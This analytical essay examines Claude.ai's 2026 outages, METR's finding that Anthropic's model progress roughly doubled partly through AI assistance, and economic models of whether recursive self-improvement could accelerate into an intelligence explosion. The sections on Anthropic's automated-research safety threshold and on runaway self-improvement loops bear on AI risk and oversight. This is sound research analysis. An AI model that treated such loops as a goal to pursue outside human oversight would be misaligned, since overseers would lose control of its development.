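The percentages barely changed, but the chat website's downtime fell by almost half between the June and August figures. The number of reported incidents fell later and by more. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026), which copies incidents from Anthropic's status page, lists 36 in both April and May, 43 in June and 44 in July, then 22 in August, nine in September and six in the first 24 days of October.

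An 80% fall in incidents from July to September is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's service became steadier, but incident counts are a rough measure. Pingoru's list for the chat website leaves out nearly three hours of errors on 24 August that Anthropic reported on its status page, perhaps because Anthropic filed them under another product. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (2026), the tracking service StatusGator counted 155 Claude outages from January to late July. Pingoru lists 159 incidents for April to July alone.

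The length of incidents can mislead even more. At least one incident was open during 365 hours of June, just over half the month. Yet Anthropic's August figure allows for only 14 hours of downtime on the chat website over a 90-day period that includes all of June. An incident can stay open while nearly everything works, or while engineers check whether a repair has held.

### Too few chips or faulty software?

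IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has blamed some outages on demand exceeding its computing capacity. The 29 July outage looks like one of these, since users got the 529 error, which indicates overload. More than 2,000 people reported problems, about half of them with Claude Code. But Anthropic did not disclose the cause during the outage, and a fault that shuts down some servers can also overload the rest.

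Other failures had little to do with a shortage of chips. An Anthropic reliability engineer explained in a forum discussion, *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (timpera, 2026), that a network fault in the company's cloud infrastructure had caused errors on 26 and 27 March. Anthropic ended them by moving the work to healthy machines. On 14 August some people could not open the status page because its security certificate, the digital document that proves a website is genuine, was invalid.

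The outage of 2 June was harder to classify. IBTimes UK attributes it to a bug in the part of Claude Code that divides a large programming job among several AI agents. But Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that customers received 529 errors as well as error 500, the general code for an internal fault. Both could be right, because a bug that makes agents repeat failed requests, for example, can overload a service that had plenty of capacity an hour earlier.

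Frequent releases can also make a service less reliable, so the two signs may offset each other. Each model a company keeps available is one more that can fail. A single incident on 5 June affected five versions of Claude, released over several months. The first to recover took 17 minutes, and the last took almost two and a half hours.

Outages continued after service improved in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* describes a login failure on the morning of 13 November. A little over an hour after Anthropic declared it resolved, a wider disruption began, which took two and a half hours to clear. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United, Apple and several others over six days of the same week. According to the press reports it collects, none of them involved a cyberattack, but some executives blamed work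 to fix security weaknesses. An outage at an AI company may therefore have a cause common to the whole software industry.

### How much the outages count against automation

The outages are good evidence against the strong claim that AI can already run a large online service without people. The Daily Perspective's *Claude can't save itself* (2026) reports that Claude reads the records of a failing system far faster than a person and notices problems that people would miss, but confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a faulty update slows down a database and requests pile up in memory. Claude might see that memory filled up just before the service failed and recommend adding more, leaving the faulty update in place. Its written explanations of past outages also look convincing but miss the deeper causes.

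AI may even be adding to the faults. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that Amazon's own AI agents caused a jump in outages in its retail business. Amazon now requires senior staff to approve changes that junior engineers make with AI. The newsletter also describes an annoying fault on Claude's website that affected paying customers and went unnoticed at Anthropic, which was using Claude to write most of its code. These are individual cases, and companies had outages long before AI agents. But the cases fit Surfing Complexity's view that AI has raised programmers' output without yet bringing similar gains in reliability.

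We can infer much less about AI research from the outages. A researcher can rerun a failed experiment, but a failed login system affects millions of people at once, so an AI could be very useful for research and still be unfit to operate the servers. A reader of Clark's newsletter, Import AI, went further and argued that the hardest software engineering is more difficult than AI research. That claim is speculative, but if it is true, a laboratory could automate all its research and still need human experts to serve a thousand times as many requests, so automated research and frequent outages could occur together.

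The outages don't rule out a large gain in efficiency, because the service stays overloaded if demand grows faster than the gain. But users were still getting overload errors in late July, which suggests that, at least until then, any gain was too small to give Anthropic ample capacity for all its customers and its own research.

We should be equally cautious about treating the quieter months from August as a sign of progress. Claude's 800 fixes in April removed nearly all of one class of errors, but incidents didn't decrease over the next three months, so the fixes can't by themselves explain the later drop. More chips, tighter limits on use, human repairs and better AI tools could all have contributed, and Anthropic's public figures don't separate their effects.

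A more useful measure would be the number of software faults per code change, leaving out overloads. If a company makes four times as many changes and has twice as many faults, customers see a less reliable service, but each change is half as likely to cause a fault. To credit AI with that improvement, the company would also have to compare changes of similar difficulty and report how many faults its agents found and repaired without help.

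## Is AI already speeding up research inside the labs?

The better evidence about AI research is inside the companies, and outsiders can learn little from release counts and outages. In 2026 Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine some of this evidence. On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of its own AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up research at a leading lab, but Anthropic has kept most of the supporting data secret.

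### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August report on the risks its models pose, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace of its research. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the company invited METR to look into that claim. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed about 15 employees.

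thezvi quotes METR's summary of what the team could see. It included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL), training compute, headcount, code volume, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out.

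The central finding is that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on everything its team saw, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

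METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic used more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but its compute was already growing, so only faster growth could explain faster progress. A check of total compute might have missed a jump in RL compute, which can grow tenfold from a small base while barely moving the total. METR had separate figures for different kinds of training, so it could have detected such a jump.

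thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes wishful thinking by the investigators a less likely explanation for the result. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though the companies do give it access to models and free tokens.

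The main weakness is secrecy. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything it had not already made public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the decision. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

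His reasons are plausible, but readers don't get the evidence they need most. A run of large compute multipliers would be the clearest sign of automated research. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public version relies mainly on benchmark scores.

### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on which tests and models METR included. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other laboratories.

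Over just one year, a one-time jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose Anthropic normally gains 16 points a year, and one model brings an extra half-year of progress, which is about how far ahead Todd thought Claude Mythos Preview was on AECI. Anthropic would gain 24 points that year, 1.5 times the usual amount, then 16 again the next year, because its underlying rate hadn't changed.

Later models are the best check on this, and METR had scores for three unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. If Mythos had been a one-off, progress should have fallen back towards its old rate with these models, but thezvi argues that it did not. Three models from about four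 months are a small sample, and they all come from one company that may have had a few unusually good months.

The estimate of the earlier rate could also be too low, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself raised this possibility. For example, if Anthropic's true earlier pace was a quarter higher than the scores suggest, the 1.9 figure would fall to 1.5.

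METR's other main caveat is that AECI tests only tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and scores on these may rise faster than skill at messier jobs. METR's finding therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models are becoming more useful to a lawyer or a manager at twice the old rate.

### Why the public index looks steady

The best score on Epoch AI's public index kept rising into September 2026 at 14 to 16 points a year, so the index alone gives no reason to think that anything had doubled.

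Both indexes can be right, because the public trend follows the best model from any company, while METR measured Anthropic alone. A laboratory that starts behind its rivals and overtakes them can double its own pace without making the public trend rise faster. Mythos, for example, was a large jump for Anthropic but an ordinary step for the industry. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other laboratories fits this explanation. However, METR could presumably include only those laboratories' released models, while it had Anthropic's newest internal ones. If OpenAI or Google also had much better unreleased models, 1.4 would be too low for the industry.

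Unreleased models explain less of the difference than one might expect. A fixed delay between finishing a model and releasing it moves the public curve to the right but doesn't change its slope. With a three-month delay, a speed-up that began in October 2025 would have begun to appear in released models in January 2026. According to thezvi, a recent system card (the document in which Anthropic describes a new model's abilities and risks) put the acceleration at about 1.7 times without the latest internal models, and adding them raised it to 1.9. Adding them mainly made it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to the jump at Mythos.

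The tests differ too, since AECI includes many private benchmarks and probably gives more weight to programming. Public scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. If a company's pace rose from 16 points a year to 30, its models would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is too little to stand out. After a year they would be 14 points above it, which should be visible. So noise might hide a very recent doubling, but probably not one that had lasted a year for the whole industry.

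### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, a trove of new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

This argument works best against a breakthrough as the explanation, because a breakthrough would normally produce one jump. It is weaker against hiring and data, because a rich company can keep hiring and buying better data. METR had Anthropic's headcount and could check whether hiring had sped up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

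People still direct the research. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them, and that little of the speedup came from projects AI carried out alone. McCandlish's statement also mentions METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

METR's central figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress roughly 60% faster than it would otherwise be. On those figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Other causes account for the remaining 0.18, so without AI Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.6 times.

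### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Rodriguez reports that, before reaching it, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. The company therefore needs to recognise early that it is approaching the threshold, but METR has twice criticised its account of its own progress.

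The first time, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that a catastrophe caused by Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own test results. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that covered too few people and offered answers that were too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it, which is close to what METR later found.

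Much of the remaining evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the year. In April, it said in the system card for Mythos Preview that it was "well short" of a doubling caused by AI. By August, it thought AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, thezvi reports. METR read both the public August report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

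Anthropic's published claims were lower than those of the outside inspectors, which is some evidence against the view that it exaggerates to attract investors. It had a reason to advertise fast progress, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. But it also had a reason to stay below a threshold that would oblige it to do more about safety.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and calls the investigators her colleagues, read their report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already. Whether she is right depends on the comparison used. If AI alone must double the pace of 2024 and 2025, METR's central figures fall short, giving a factor of 1.6. If overall progress were three times as fast, with 80% of the increase due to AI, AI's factor would be 2.1, and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold.

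The earlier wording of the threshold used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the standard. The industry's best ECI score rose about half as fast before April 2024 as it did afterwards, so Anthropic might be progressing more than three times as fast as that standard. But part of the difference would come from reasoning models, which human researchers developed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to its policy, so the older wording may no longer be decisive.

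McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The analysis would be most useful if it included Anthropic's estimate of how fast it would be progressing without AI, since most of the disagreement is about that number.

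### What eight times the code is worth

Before METR's assessment, the most widely quoted evidence was about programming. Benzinga reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems. This share is a poor measure of speed because it stops rising once AI writes nearly all the code. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, when the company produced 2.5 times as much code per contributor as in 2021–2024. That multiple had risen to eight by the second quarter of 2026.

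Volume at least keeps growing, but programming is only part of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code means for a researcher's total output. He starts with a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

Here M is the growth in code output, β is the share of working time researchers spent programming before AI, and U is the resulting growth in their total output. If they spent half their time programming, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

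This formula assumes that researchers can replace some of their other work with more code, but only up to a point. Kwa also considered what happens if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. One might expect the answer to change a lot, but it hardly does:

| How well code replaces other work | Code per hour of programming | Share of time now spent programming | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
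| Badly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Very well | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

This is because all three cases must produce the same eightfold growth in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time programming. They could then have written eight times as much code only if AI had made them extremely fast at it, which would free most of their day for other things. If code is a very good substitute, they program nearly all day, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough. Kwa can also rule out the extreme case in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because code output could then have at most doubled.

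The result is much more sensitive to β, as Kwa acknowledges. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time programming, eight times the code would mean 1.9 times the output, and at 70% it would mean 4.3 times. Kwa used 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable, and kept it fixed for simplicity.

A line of code may also accomplish less than it used to. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude needs 1.83 times as many lines as a human for the same purpose, the real growth is 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. This lowers Kwa's estimate of researcher output to between 1.8 and 2.1, in a version where AI helps less with the most important code.

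AI can also lead people to write code they would never have bothered with otherwise. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. Researchers may also program more than their work needs because programming with AI may be fun. On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive in the other half of their job, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

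Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He presents it as his opinion, says that others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person has. His estimate is still a far better way to interpret the company's statistic than assuming that eight times as much code means eight times as much research.

### Are Anthropic's researchers twelve times as productive?

The largest figure in METR's assessment comes from Anthropic's employees. According to The Indian Express, those using the most capable internal model reported being on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

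The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. A few huge answers can also make an average misleading. If nine people report a factor of 3 and one reports 93, the average is 12, which is far from anyone's answer.

A 2025 trial by METR showed how wrong such impressions can be. IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the trial, which involved 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each listed real tasks, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Most chose Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

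Critics of AI often cite the 19% slowdown, but it is now poor evidence about what AI can do for a researcher, because it was measured with models from early 2025 and programmers who knew their code extremely well. The gap between the programmers' estimated speedup and the measured result is more relevant. If "20% faster" means 20% less time, they overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's figure from 12 to 8, which is still very large. But nobody knows whether the error stays constant as the claimed benefit grows.

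Kwa writes that developers' preference for using AI has made it impossible to run a new randomised trial with newer models. Participants in such a trial must do some of their tasks without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes and doesn't help with the others, so it saves 3.75 hours. If she keeps the first five out of the trial because she refuses to do them by hand, the trial will find that AI saves no time. The people who benefit most may also decline to take part. A trial can therefore become less reliable as the tools become more useful, and it will then tend to underestimate the benefit.

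Surveys have since improved. In May, METR (2026) reported the results of a survey that measured AI's effects on the speed and value of people's work separately. The median answers were 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who makes three charts in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but the second and third charts may be worth little. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR still saw reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

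In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI had multiplied respondents' output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its current position and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

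Even a true fourfold gain for researchers would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed-up of research is roughly

(researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, the formula translates the various claims as follows:

| Researcher uplift | Basis | Implied speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
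| 1.8–2.1× | Kwa, allowing for longer code | 1.4–1.5× |
| 2.8× | Kwa, eight times the code | 1.8× |
| 4× | Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 2.1× |
| 6× | Staff reports on Mythos 5 | 2.7× |
| 12× | Staff reports on the best internal model | 3.9× |

METR's figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, which lies between Kwa's two rows. If 12 were the right number for the whole laboratory and had lasted for most of the year, Anthropic's scores should have risen much faster than they did. The internal model is new, so part of its effect may not show in the scores yet. The agreement with Kwa is encouraging but partly luck, because his code figures come from the spring, METR's estimate is for October, and the exponents are Greenblatt's guess.

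### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic has also begun to publish an R&D Automation Index, which rates each part of its AI research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

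A modest improvement in Claude could have produced the sharp rise from 1% to 26%, because the scale has steps. If Claude was already close to being able to lead on many tasks in February, a small gain would have moved all of them up a step at about the same time. The ratings are also hard to check, because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The company acknowledges the risk of letting AI judge AI's work, and there is no standard method for comparing the results with those of other laboratories.

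The index doesn't measure speed either. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and made no difference to the other 74%, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. For METR's larger estimate to be right, AI must also help a good deal with work that people still lead, as Anthropic's staff described in the interviews.

OpenAI has published a chart of what its median researcher spends on programming agents each day, which is reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Daily spending was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. At that last rate, a year's use would cost about $150,000 per researcher. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

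Spending shows that researchers want the tool, or at least that OpenAI lets them use as much as they like, but it doesn't show how much work they do with it. If a new model costs three times as much per token and researchers use it exactly as they used the old one, their spending triples without any extra research.

OpenAI's data on results are more mixed. Its agents' success rates on research tasks of a few hours rose quickly in 2026, but Naam stresses that the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time grew slowly. That slow growth is a good reason to supervise agents, but they could still speed up the lab's research, because researchers can restart the experiments that fail.

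OpenAI's closest equivalent to METR's measurement is its internal version of the ECI, which has risen only slightly faster than the public index. Either OpenAI has gained less from AI than Anthropic, or its gains came too late to show up. The second is plausible because most of the growth in its researchers' use of agents happened in August, and the models they were developing then had not yet been finished and tested.

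## Would the speed-up feed on itself or fade?

METR's central figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That might be a one-time gain or the start of a loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces still better AI. Which it is depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### How the loop works

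The two main inputs to AI research are labour (the time that people and AI agents spend thinking, programming and interpreting results) and compute for experiments. Researchers use both to find compute multipliers, which, together with training compute, determine how capable the next model is. That model then does more of the labour in the next round. If it also needs less compute to run, the same chips can run more copies of it. Diminishing returns work against this feedback, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

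Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, asked which force would win once AI could do all the research, even if the number of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on a number they call r:

r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. This larger workforce completes the next doubling of efficiency in the same time as the last if it takes twice as much work, and sooner if it takes less than that.

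In this simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 12 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

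In the bottom row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 4.6 years. Something would stop that in practice, but ten doublings would already make software about a thousand times as efficient. The top row doesn't imply a wall either, because progress could jump before it fades. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

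Close to the dividing line, the difference is hard to see. With r at 1.05, the tenth doubling would still take 4.5 months.

Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to run a leading system at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017.

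Counting only people may make r look too high, however, because researchers were also getting more compute. If efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r is 1.6. But if their compute for experiments also quadruples and matters as much as their labour, total effort grows 2.8-fold and r is only about 1.06.

### Cotra's estimate

The day after METR published its finding, Cotra (2026) applied this kind of model to it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She wrote in a personal capacity and had seen only the public report. She concluded that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have increased research labour far more than twofold.

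She first separates software from training compute. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to advance three times as fast as before.

The second step concerns how research produces software improvements. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

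speed of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra experiment compute, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour. The size of Anthropic's speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, so she uses a range of two to three times for software, which gives four to nine times for labour.

Each step rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The next table changes one at a time.

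| Assumption | Software speed-up needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 3× | 9× |
| Software normally supplies two-thirds of progress | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Software normally supplies one-third | 4× | 16× |
| AI made progress 1.6 times as fast, instead of twice | 2.2× | 4.8× |
| Training compute contributes 1.5 units instead of one | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| Experiment compute is twice what the old trend implied | 3× | 4.5× |
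| Labour counts for 30% of research, instead of half | 3× | 39× |

Critics have disputed the assumption about compute. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's gains seem to come from compute spending that is growing even faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. But experiments also use compute, and a jump in that use would lower Cotra's estimate of labour without changing the figures for training compute.

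Cotra's third step raises the estimate because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the new pace. She guesses that the labour uplift now has to be about tenfold. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside, and notes that it is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff report.

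The third step depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year and r is 1. Keeping software progress at twice its normal pace takes four times the labour at the start, 12 times after six months and 36 times after a year. Keeping it at three times its normal pace takes nine times the labour at the start and 81 times after six months. An uplift of 10 therefore fits a software speed-up of about two that lasted several months, but a speed-up of three that lasted as long would fit only if r were well above 1.

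Cotra's reasoning makes the staff's answers less absurd. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold uplift makes research 3.9 times as fast. If research accounts for only half of progress, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, which METR would not find surprising. But Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Cotra writes in her subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything. Her derivation estimates how much AI helps now, but leaves open whether the feedback loop is strong enough for the acceleration to compound.

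### How strong is the loop now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, tries to measure that strength. Cunningham and eight co-authors look for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue without any growth in human labour or compute. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
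- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency grows

The authors put the first number at 1, because software efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the speed-up to feed on itself, the second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

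Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about that second number. As a rough check, they used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, though they think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

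The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as an Epoch AI author guesses, and research effort still only triples, the required gain falls from 15% a point to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. But that estimate comes from staff describing their own work, and labour is only part of research. If labour counts for half, total research effort rose by about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

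Newer reports from Anthropic don't change this conclusion much. Staff said their uplift doubled from about 6 to 12 within a few months. To reach the threshold of 15% per ECI point, uplift would have to double within about five points, which Anthropic now gains in roughly two months. So even if these very large claims are accurate, the loop appears to be near or below the threshold.

A loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI might rapidly improve the parts of model training where results are easy to check and do little for the rest. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run. Making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can't make the run more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

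They also warn that AI may improve quickly at optimising algorithms without becoming equally useful in the wider economy. In that case, gains in software efficiency could accelerate for some time with little effect on economic growth.

### More agents and harder ideas

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more pessimistic, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, it has about 60% of the strength it needs. The two estimates aren't independent, because Naam's chart of the loop uses their model.

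Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. He reports in a follow-up article that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. At those rates, each doubling of tokens yielded roughly 7% more experiments, and doubling the experiments would have taken more than a thousand times the tokens.

This is good evidence against treating token use as a measure of research, but weaker evidence of how much the agents contributed. If OpenAI's researchers had little spare compute, they could not have run many more experiments however good their agents were. They may also have used the agents to choose better experiments or to run larger ones. Counting experiments would miss any gain from learning more from each one.

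The follow-up is mainly about whether large numbers of agents can make up for the limits of each one. In their illustration, Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam argues that this holds for separate jobs but fails when many agents work on one hard problem. In the larger experiments he reviews, doubling the number of agents added a fixed improvement at best. He acknowledges that there are few such experiments.

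Returns like these would be too weak for a runaway loop. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents, but doubling the agents adds only one unit to their output, and each doubling of efficiency takes 20% more research than the last.

| Doubling of efficiency | Research needed | Output of the agents | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0 | 1 | 6 months |
| 2nd | 1.2 | 2 | 3.6 months |
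| 5th | 2.1 | 5 | 2.5 months |
| 10th | 5.2 | 10 | 3.1 months |
| 20th | 32 | 20 | 9.6 months |

This loop eventually fades, but for the first year and a half it looks like a runaway loop. A short period of acceleration, even a steep one, can't show whether a loop will run away or fade.

Naam's objection is weaker where research consists of many separate small problems, as in Greenblatt's example of filtering training text in thousands of different ways. If there is enough compute, each agent can test its own filter without waiting for the others. Later models should also be better researchers individually, and that gain does not depend on how well agents work in parallel.

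Noah Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Eth and Davidson include diminishing returns in their model, so they would agree that ideas get harder to find. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.8 times as much cumulative effort as the one before, but progress still accelerates. Rising difficulty therefore makes a runaway loop less likely but doesn't rule it out. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of research rises faster than AI's contribution to it.

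### Experiments, training time and lost gains

A lack of compute for experiments may be the most serious obstacle. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other research. A growing number of automated researchers would have to share the compute available for that work.

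Under Cotra's formula, doubling the automated workforce with no extra compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast. That raises the threshold for a runaway loop from an r of 1 to an r of 2. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. If software twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, workforce and experiments both double, and the threshold falls back to 1.

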